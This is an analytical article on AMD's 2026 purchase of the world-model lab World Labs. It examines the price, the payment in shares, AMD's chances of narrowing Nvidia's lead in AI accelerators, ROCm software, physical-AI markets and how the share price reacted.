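The lab's earlier valuation is a better guide. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that World Labs was discussing new funding at a valuation of about $5 billion. Eight months later, AMD paid 64% more than that. If the $5 billion did not include the $1 billion that investors then put in, the company was worth $6 billion after the round and AMD's premium was 37%. That would be fairly normal, since buyers of listed companies often pay 20 to 40% above the market price to gain control. World Labs had also bought SceniX and introduced Atlas between the January report and AMD's purchase.

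Private valuations are weak evidence, though. A few investors set them, and those investors usually receive special rights. Both AMD and Nvidia also had business reasons to invest in a company that might buy their chips. Later deals can't show that AMD's price was fair either if their investors use it as a benchmark, as 雷峰网 suggests they will.

### Why it matters that AMD paid in shares

World Labs had become cheaper when measured in AMD shares. At the start of 2026, an AMD share cost roughly $210, so a $5 billion purchase would have taken about 24 million shares. By November, AMD could pay $8.2 billion with 15 million shares.

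Investors were also paying a lot for each dollar of AMD's profit. Its second-quarter earnings of $1.38 a share come to $5.52 at an annual rate. At $547, a share cost 99 times that. The new shares therefore gave World Labs' owners a claim on only a small part of AMD's current profit:

14,978,322 shares × $5.52 ≈ $83 million a year

Paying in cash would have cost AMD more at first, because $8.2 billion earns $328 million a year before tax at 4% interest. AMD may also need its cash for manufacturing capacity and for the $5 billion it has promised to invest in Anthropic.

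This doesn't make the purchase a bargain. AMD's shares are expensive because investors expect its profit to grow quickly. If profit per share rises tenfold, the shares it issued will have a claim on about $830 million a year. Paying in stock saves existing shareholders money only if the stock is overpriced. If the market price is right, they have given up $8.2 billion of value, just as they would have with cash. AMD's managers may have thought the shares were overpriced, but the sellers could have thought so too and asked for more.

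The small size of the deal relative to AMD, under 1% of its market value, shows that AMD could afford a mistake. It says nothing about whether the purchase was a good one. A rough target is more useful. If shareholders want a 10% annual return on $8.2 billion, World Labs has to add $820 million a year to AMD's profit. If AMD keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs this much more revenue:

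$820 million ÷ 0.25 ≈ $3.3 billion a year

That is a little over a fifth of a gigawatt of accelerators a year, assuming $15 billion per gigawatt. If the extra sales start four years late because they depend on new chips, the target rises to about $4.8 billion a year to compensate shareholders for the wait.

This target is not large for AMD's accelerator business as a whole. AMD could meet it if a small improvement persuaded OpenAI or Meta to order slightly more, but those customers already tell AMD what they want. World Labs would have to find an improvement those customers had missed, or bring in several billion dollars a year from robotics and simulation companies, few of which buy accelerators on that scale today.

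## How far could the purchase narrow Nvidia's lead?

The purchase will probably narrow Nvidia's lead very little before 2029, mainly because the lead is large. In their latest quarters, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 12.6 times AMD's, and in AI hardware alone the ratio was at least twice as high. Even if AMD earned enough from World Labs to justify the price, its share of the two companies' combined AI sales could rise by only about half a percentage point.

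### Revenue and market share

The table compares Nvidia's results for the quarter ended 25 October 2026 with AMD's for the quarter ended 26 September. AMD's figures come from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of its results.

| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $115.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Growth over a year | 103% | 45% |
| Data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
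| Growth over a year | 110% | 97% |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 54% |
| Operating income | $77.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Forecast revenue for the next quarter | $130 billion | $17 billion |

AMD's data-centre revenue grew 97% in a record quarter, but Nvidia's grew faster from a much larger base. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been about 11.8 times AMD's a year earlier, and that ratio rose slightly over the year.

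Much of AMD's data-centre revenue also comes from server CPUs, where its main rival is Intel. In *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, Kovar (2026) reports that Su said server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled. The whole division grew by 97%, so its AI products must have grown by less than that. They should grow faster from now on, because AMD only began shipping the MI455X in volume during the quarter.

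AMD's results don't list accelerator sales separately, but they can't have been more than half of the total. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), an account of AMD's call with analysts, the company expects its AI products to overtake server CPUs in the fourth quarter. In the third quarter they therefore brought in less than $4.3 billion, which gives an upper limit for AMD's share of the two companies' sales:

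$4.3 billion ÷ ($4.3 billion + $107.6 billion) ≈ 3.8%

Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment. If networking made up a fifth of it, AMD's share of the rest would be at most 4.7%. AMD's share of the whole market is even lower, because Google, Amazon and others also make accelerators.

AMD's share should rise in the fourth quarter. The company forecasts revenue of $17 billion. If its PC, gaming and embedded businesses bring in as much as before, about $12.2 billion of that would come from data centres, and more than half of the data-centre revenue should come from AI. Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be about $121 billion if data centres again provide 93% of its total revenue. AMD's AI revenue would then make up at least 4.8% of the two companies' figures combined.

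A failed acquisition of this size would also hurt AMD much more than Nvidia. Nvidia earns as much operating profit in ten days as AMD paid for World Labs, while AMD needs almost nine months to earn that much at its third-quarter rate.

### What the forecasts for 2027 imply

郑 (2026) reports in *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%* that AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, and data-centre products to bring in more than 80% of the total. EconoTimes' *AMD’s 2027 Revenue Outlook Implies Nearly $94 Billion in Sales* (2026) estimates AMD's 2026 revenue at $52.2 billion, so 80% growth would add about $42 billion.

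Nvidia expects to grow by about 75% in its fiscal year 2028, which covers nearly the same months, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That rate is close to AMD's, but Nvidia's revenue is much larger. Its last two quarters and its forecast for the current one add up to $342 billion. Growth of 75% on those three quarters alone would add $257 billion, about six times AMD's increase.

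AMD's accelerator sales should grow faster than the company as a whole. In August, Su hinted that 2027 Instinct revenue could exceed $30 billion (Wang, 2026, *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*). Kovar mentions plans to install roughly three gigawatts of AMD hardware in 2027, which would be worth $45 billion at an assumed $15 billion per gigawatt.

The next table compares these figures with about $557 billion for Nvidia's data-centre business, which is $342 billion increased by 75% and then multiplied by 93%. This figure leaves out one quarter of Nvidia's current fiscal year, so the table overstates AMD's share. The last row adds the $3.3 billion a year in extra sales that AMD would need to earn a 10% return on the price of World Labs.

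| AMD's AI sales in 2027 | AMD's share of the two companies' total |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | At most 5.1% |
| $45 billion | At most 7.5% |
| $48.3 billion | At most 8.0% |

So AMD could gain several percentage points by 2027, but nearly all of the gain would come from Helios and from agreements AMD signed before the purchase. The half a point from World Labs is unlikely to come that soon, because it depends on new products or on customers AMD doesn't have yet.

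Server CPUs may help AMD more than physical AI over the same period. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth engines* (Wheatley, 2026) describes strong demand for CPUs to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027. That would make the company bigger and richer without taking any accelerator sales from Nvidia.

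### Which causes of the lead World Labs can affect

Chip specifications explain little of Nvidia's current lead. AMD's MI455X has about 15% more peak 8-bit speed than Nvidia's Rubin and about 6% more memory bandwidth, yet Nvidia's accelerator sales are 25 times AMD's. World Labs could improve the chips AMD designs for the end of the decade, but AMD needs other improvements more.

Racks and networking have mattered more, because large customers want thousands of accelerators to work together reliably. Until this year AMD had no rack-scale system to sell them. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle now run their models on the first Helios racks, and Su says early performance is very strong. The racks have been running for only a few months, which is too short a time to know how often they will fail or how quickly AMD can repair them. World Labs could test Helios with its own models,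 but a lab of 70 people will find far fewer faults than five of the industry's largest customers.

Supply could also limit how far AMD catches up. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose in one quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's SEC filing. AMD also has to secure chips from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, along with memory and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Su met suppliers in Taiwan in October and said afterwards that AMD would have substantially more supply in the coming year, Wheatley reports, but she admitted that demand was still higher, according to 郑.

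The shortage limits how much World Labs can increase AMD's sales in the short run. If AMD can already sell every accelerator it makes, a robotics company that chooses Instinct because of Atlas takes chips that OpenAI or Meta would have bought, and AMD's revenue stays about the same unless the new customer pays more. AMD may still want such customers, because depending on five or six very large buyers is risky, but they won't increase its market share until supply catches up.

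That leaves software and the habits of developers. World Labs can affect both, though only in part of the market.

### ROCm and CUDA

ROCm and CUDA are hard to compare directly because each runs on its own company's chips. If an AMD system is slower than an Nvidia one, the cause could be the chip or the software. One way to separate their effects is to measure what fraction of each chip's theoretical speed the software achieves.

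In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis timed large matrix multiplications in a 16-bit format on AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's H100. The MI300X has a theoretical peak of 1,307 trillion operations a second, 32% higher than the H100's 989 trillion. In the tests, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion, or 47% of its peak, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73%. The MI300X was therefore about 14% slower. SemiAnalysis also ran into many bugs in AMD's public software and needed help from AMD's engineers to get some tests running.

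The results improved in 2025. In June, AMD took part for the first time in the training round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit results for the same tasks. Its MI325X was up to 8% faster than systems with Nvidia's H200 at fine-tuning a language model, Llama 2 70B. On paper the MI325X again had an advantage of about 32%, so AMD was still getting less out of its chip than Nvidia, but the deficit had become a small lead. (MLPerf tests a whole training task, so the two results are only roughly comparable.)

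In February 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that AMD's MI355X competed well with Nvidia's B200 in some tests of the DeepSeek R1 language model, but fell behind when engineers combined several ways of speeding up inference, such as using 4-bit numbers and running different stages of a request on different machines. Leading AI companies combine these methods, so performance with all of them matters more to them than the speed of a single chip. The tests came before the MI455X and ROCm 10, the version of AMD's GPU software released this autumn.

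Comparing two versions of ROCm on the same chip measures software progress more cleanly. AMD said in 2025 that ROCm 7 ran inference about 3.5 times as fast as ROCm 6 on the MI300X, averaged over three language models. This is AMD's own figure, and the gain is so large partly because ROCm 6 was slow.

### Did AMD's earlier software purchases help?

These gains followed AMD's purchases of two software companies, Nod.ai in 2023 and Silo AI in 2024. But AMD had owned Nod.ai for more than a year when SemiAnalysis published the poor results for AMD in December 2024, so if that purchase helped, it took a long time.

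Other explanations are at least as plausible. After the criticism, Su met SemiAnalysis, and AMD put more people and machines into testing ROCm. Volunteers and companies outside AMD also improved vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running language models on both AMD and Nvidia chips. Large customers such as Meta and OpenAI had good reason to fix problems themselves. AMD has published nothing showing how much the acquired engineers contributed, so its past acquisitions are only weak evidence that World Labs will improve ROCm.

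Lately AI has done some of the work of getting software to run on AMD's chips. On the November call, Su said that one Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get the company's newest model running well on a rack of MI355X accelerators in a weekend. ROCm 10 includes a tool that looks for bottlenecks in a program and tests possible fixes, which AMD says can reduce weeks of work to hours. Both claims come from AMD, which sells the chips, and Anthropic has some of the best engineers and models in the world. A robotics company with a large simulator built on Nvidia's graphics software would find the move to AMD harder.

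Even so, if coding agents make it easy to move programs between chips, they will weaken one of Nvidia's main advantages whether or not AMD owns a model lab. They would also make World Labs less useful to AMD for keeping customers, because a company that adopted Atlas on AMD's accelerators could easily move it to Nvidia's if AMD's licence allowed it.

World Labs will help ROCm most directly by getting AMD's programmers to fix what slows down world models, as it did before the purchase. Nobody outside the two companies has compared Atlas on AMD's and Nvidia's current accelerators. If AMD published what it costs to generate a minute of video on each, using a test others could repeat, customers would learn more than they would from another general claim about ROCm.

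### How large is physical AI now?

Chips inside cars and robots still appear to be a very small part of Nvidia's business. The company now divides its reported revenue into data centres and "edge computing", which covers everything else, including those chips and graphics cards for PCs. Edge computing brought in $8.2 billion, or 7% of the total, and grew by 42%, much more slowly than data centres.

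A year earlier, Nvidia still reported automotive and robotics revenue separately. It was $592 million for the quarter, or 1% of the company's $57 billion total. If that revenue has since grown by the same 42%, it is now about $840 million, or 0.7% of the total.

This leaves out the accelerators that car and robot makers use to train their models, which Nvidia counts under data centres. In January 2025, Nvidia expected its automotive business, including that hardware, to reach about $5 billion in the following fiscal year. That would have been a little over 2% of the $216 billion it earned that year. Data-centre hardware therefore seems to account for most of what Nvidia earns from physical AI. This suits AMD, which hopes to sell its Instinct GPUs for data centres.

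At $840 million a quarter, Nvidia's sales of chips for cars and robots would come to about $3.4 billion a year. AMD needs roughly that much in extra sales to justify the price of World Labs. It can't expect that from today's market, so it has to count on the market growing.

AMD's forecast for data-centre accelerators is a better starting point than the market of several trillion dollars that Sharma, the Counterpoint analyst, expects. A figure that large presumably includes much more than chips, such as the robots themselves and the work they do. *AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that AMD expects customers to spend about $1.4 trillion a year on data-centre accelerators by 2030. If a twentieth of that spending were for robots, vehicles and simulation, it would come to $70 billion, and $3.3 billion would be less than 5% of that.

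That target looks achievable, but only sales that AMD would have missed without World Labs count towards it. A robot maker that buys Instinct GPUs because they are cheaper, or because Nvidia's have sold out, would have bought them anyway. The $1.4 trillion figure may also be too high, because it is a chipmaker's forecast of demand for its own products.

AMD already has a sizeable business in chips for machines. Its embedded division, built largely on Xilinx, brought in $1.1 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of AMD's revenue, and grew by 29%. Its customers include car makers, aerospace companies and makers of industrial and telecoms equipment. AMD expects more than $18 billion of "design wins" in 2026, which are customers' decisions to build its chips into future products. This revenue will arrive over many years, and few of the design wins are likely to involve world models. But they give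 AMD contacts at companies that might later want to simulate a factory or train a robot.

### Which developers use Nvidia's tools

Nvidia has many users in robotics and self-driving. The first companies to adopt Cosmos, which Nvidia introduced in January 2025, included the robot maker 1X, the self-driving truck company Waabi, the Chinese car maker XPeng and Uber. Toyota has chosen Nvidia's computers for future cars, and Mercedes-Benz uses both Nvidia's chips and its driving software.

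These lists don't show how much each company depends on Nvidia, and some may have tried Cosmos for a single project. Companies can also buy one layer from Nvidia without buying the next. Tesla, for example, trained its driving models on Nvidia GPUs but designs the chips that run them in its cars. Tesla has also used AMD processors for the screens in its cars, and Subaru chose an AMD chip for EyeSight, its driver-assistance system. AMD already sells components to car makers, then, but not the tools they use to develop their models.

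AMD has improved its offering for robot developers this year, mainly with the Ryzen AI Embedded X100 processors. World Labs gives it something to show developers before they choose a chip. Whether that leads to sales depends largely on what hardware World Labs' models will run on, and AMD has not made that clear publicly. Models that also run on Nvidia's hardware would reach more developers but give them less reason to switch to AMD.

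AMD can avoid part of this problem by offering Atlas as an online service. Users would then see only the pictures, and AMD could run the service on its own accelerators without asking anyone to change suppliers. Live worlds need so much hardware that even a modest audience would matter. At $15 billion per gigawatt and 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, each accelerator costs $37,500 with its share of the rack:

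$3.3 billion ÷ $37,500 = 88,000 accelerators

If every user needs a whole accelerator, as with RTFM, 88,000 people using live worlds at the same time would occupy all 88,000 accelerators. A popular online game attracts more players than that. But at the $1 to $2 per user-hour that Odyssey reports, serving 88,000 users around the clock would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.5 billion a year. The audience would also have to grow by 88,000 each year for AMD to keep selling that many new accelerators. Better software would lower the price for users, but it would also reduce the number of accelerators AMD sells per user.

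Artists and designers may be the easiest customers to reach, since they already use Marble and Atlas. AMD says new desktops and laptops with its Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 chips can run models with up to 300 billion parameters. A version of Atlas that worked well on such a machine could help sell workstations within a year or two, although AMD expects the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027. It would do little to narrow Nvidia's lead in data centres.

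### How investors reacted

AMD's shares barely moved after hours on 28 September, when it announced the purchase. This is the better of the two dates for judging investors' reaction, because the news was fresh. But such a small move only rules out a strong reaction. If investors had thought World Labs was worth half the purchase price, AMD's shares should have fallen by less than 0.5%, and they often move by several times that in a day. On 3 November, for example, they rose by 3.65% before AMD published its results.

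AMD's shares fell more than 5% on 16 November, when it announced that the purchase was complete, but World Labs was too small to explain the drop. At $547 a share, AMD was worth about $913 billion, and 5% of that is $46 billion, more than five times the price of the lab. Even if investors had decided that the lab was worthless, that would not have justified so large a fall. They had also known about the purchase for seven weeks and had little reason to doubt that it would go through.

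Chip shares were unusually volatile that autumn. Wheatley reports that Intel's shares fell more than 30% in one day at the end of October after a weak forecast. AMD rose as much as 9% after hours on 3 November, following its results, but was trading 1.2% lower before the market opened the next morning, according to a headline from EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026).

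Nvidia's troubles make November's prices even harder to interpret. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in mid-November, within days of AMD closing its purchase. Colette Kress, the finance chief, was running the company when it published its results on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's shares then fell about 13% despite record profits, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), which also mentions an SEC investigation into Nvidia's accounting. NPR reported that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.

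Trouble at Nvidia could raise or lower AMD's share price. Investors might expect AMD to win customers from a distracted rival, or they might sell shares in all AI chip companies. On 15 November, the day before AMD announced the closing, EconoTimes relayed a Fortune report that the investor Sam Sugarman had suggested Su as Huang's successor. The chance of losing the chief executive who rebuilt AMD would have mattered much more to its shareholders than the completion of a purchase they already expected.
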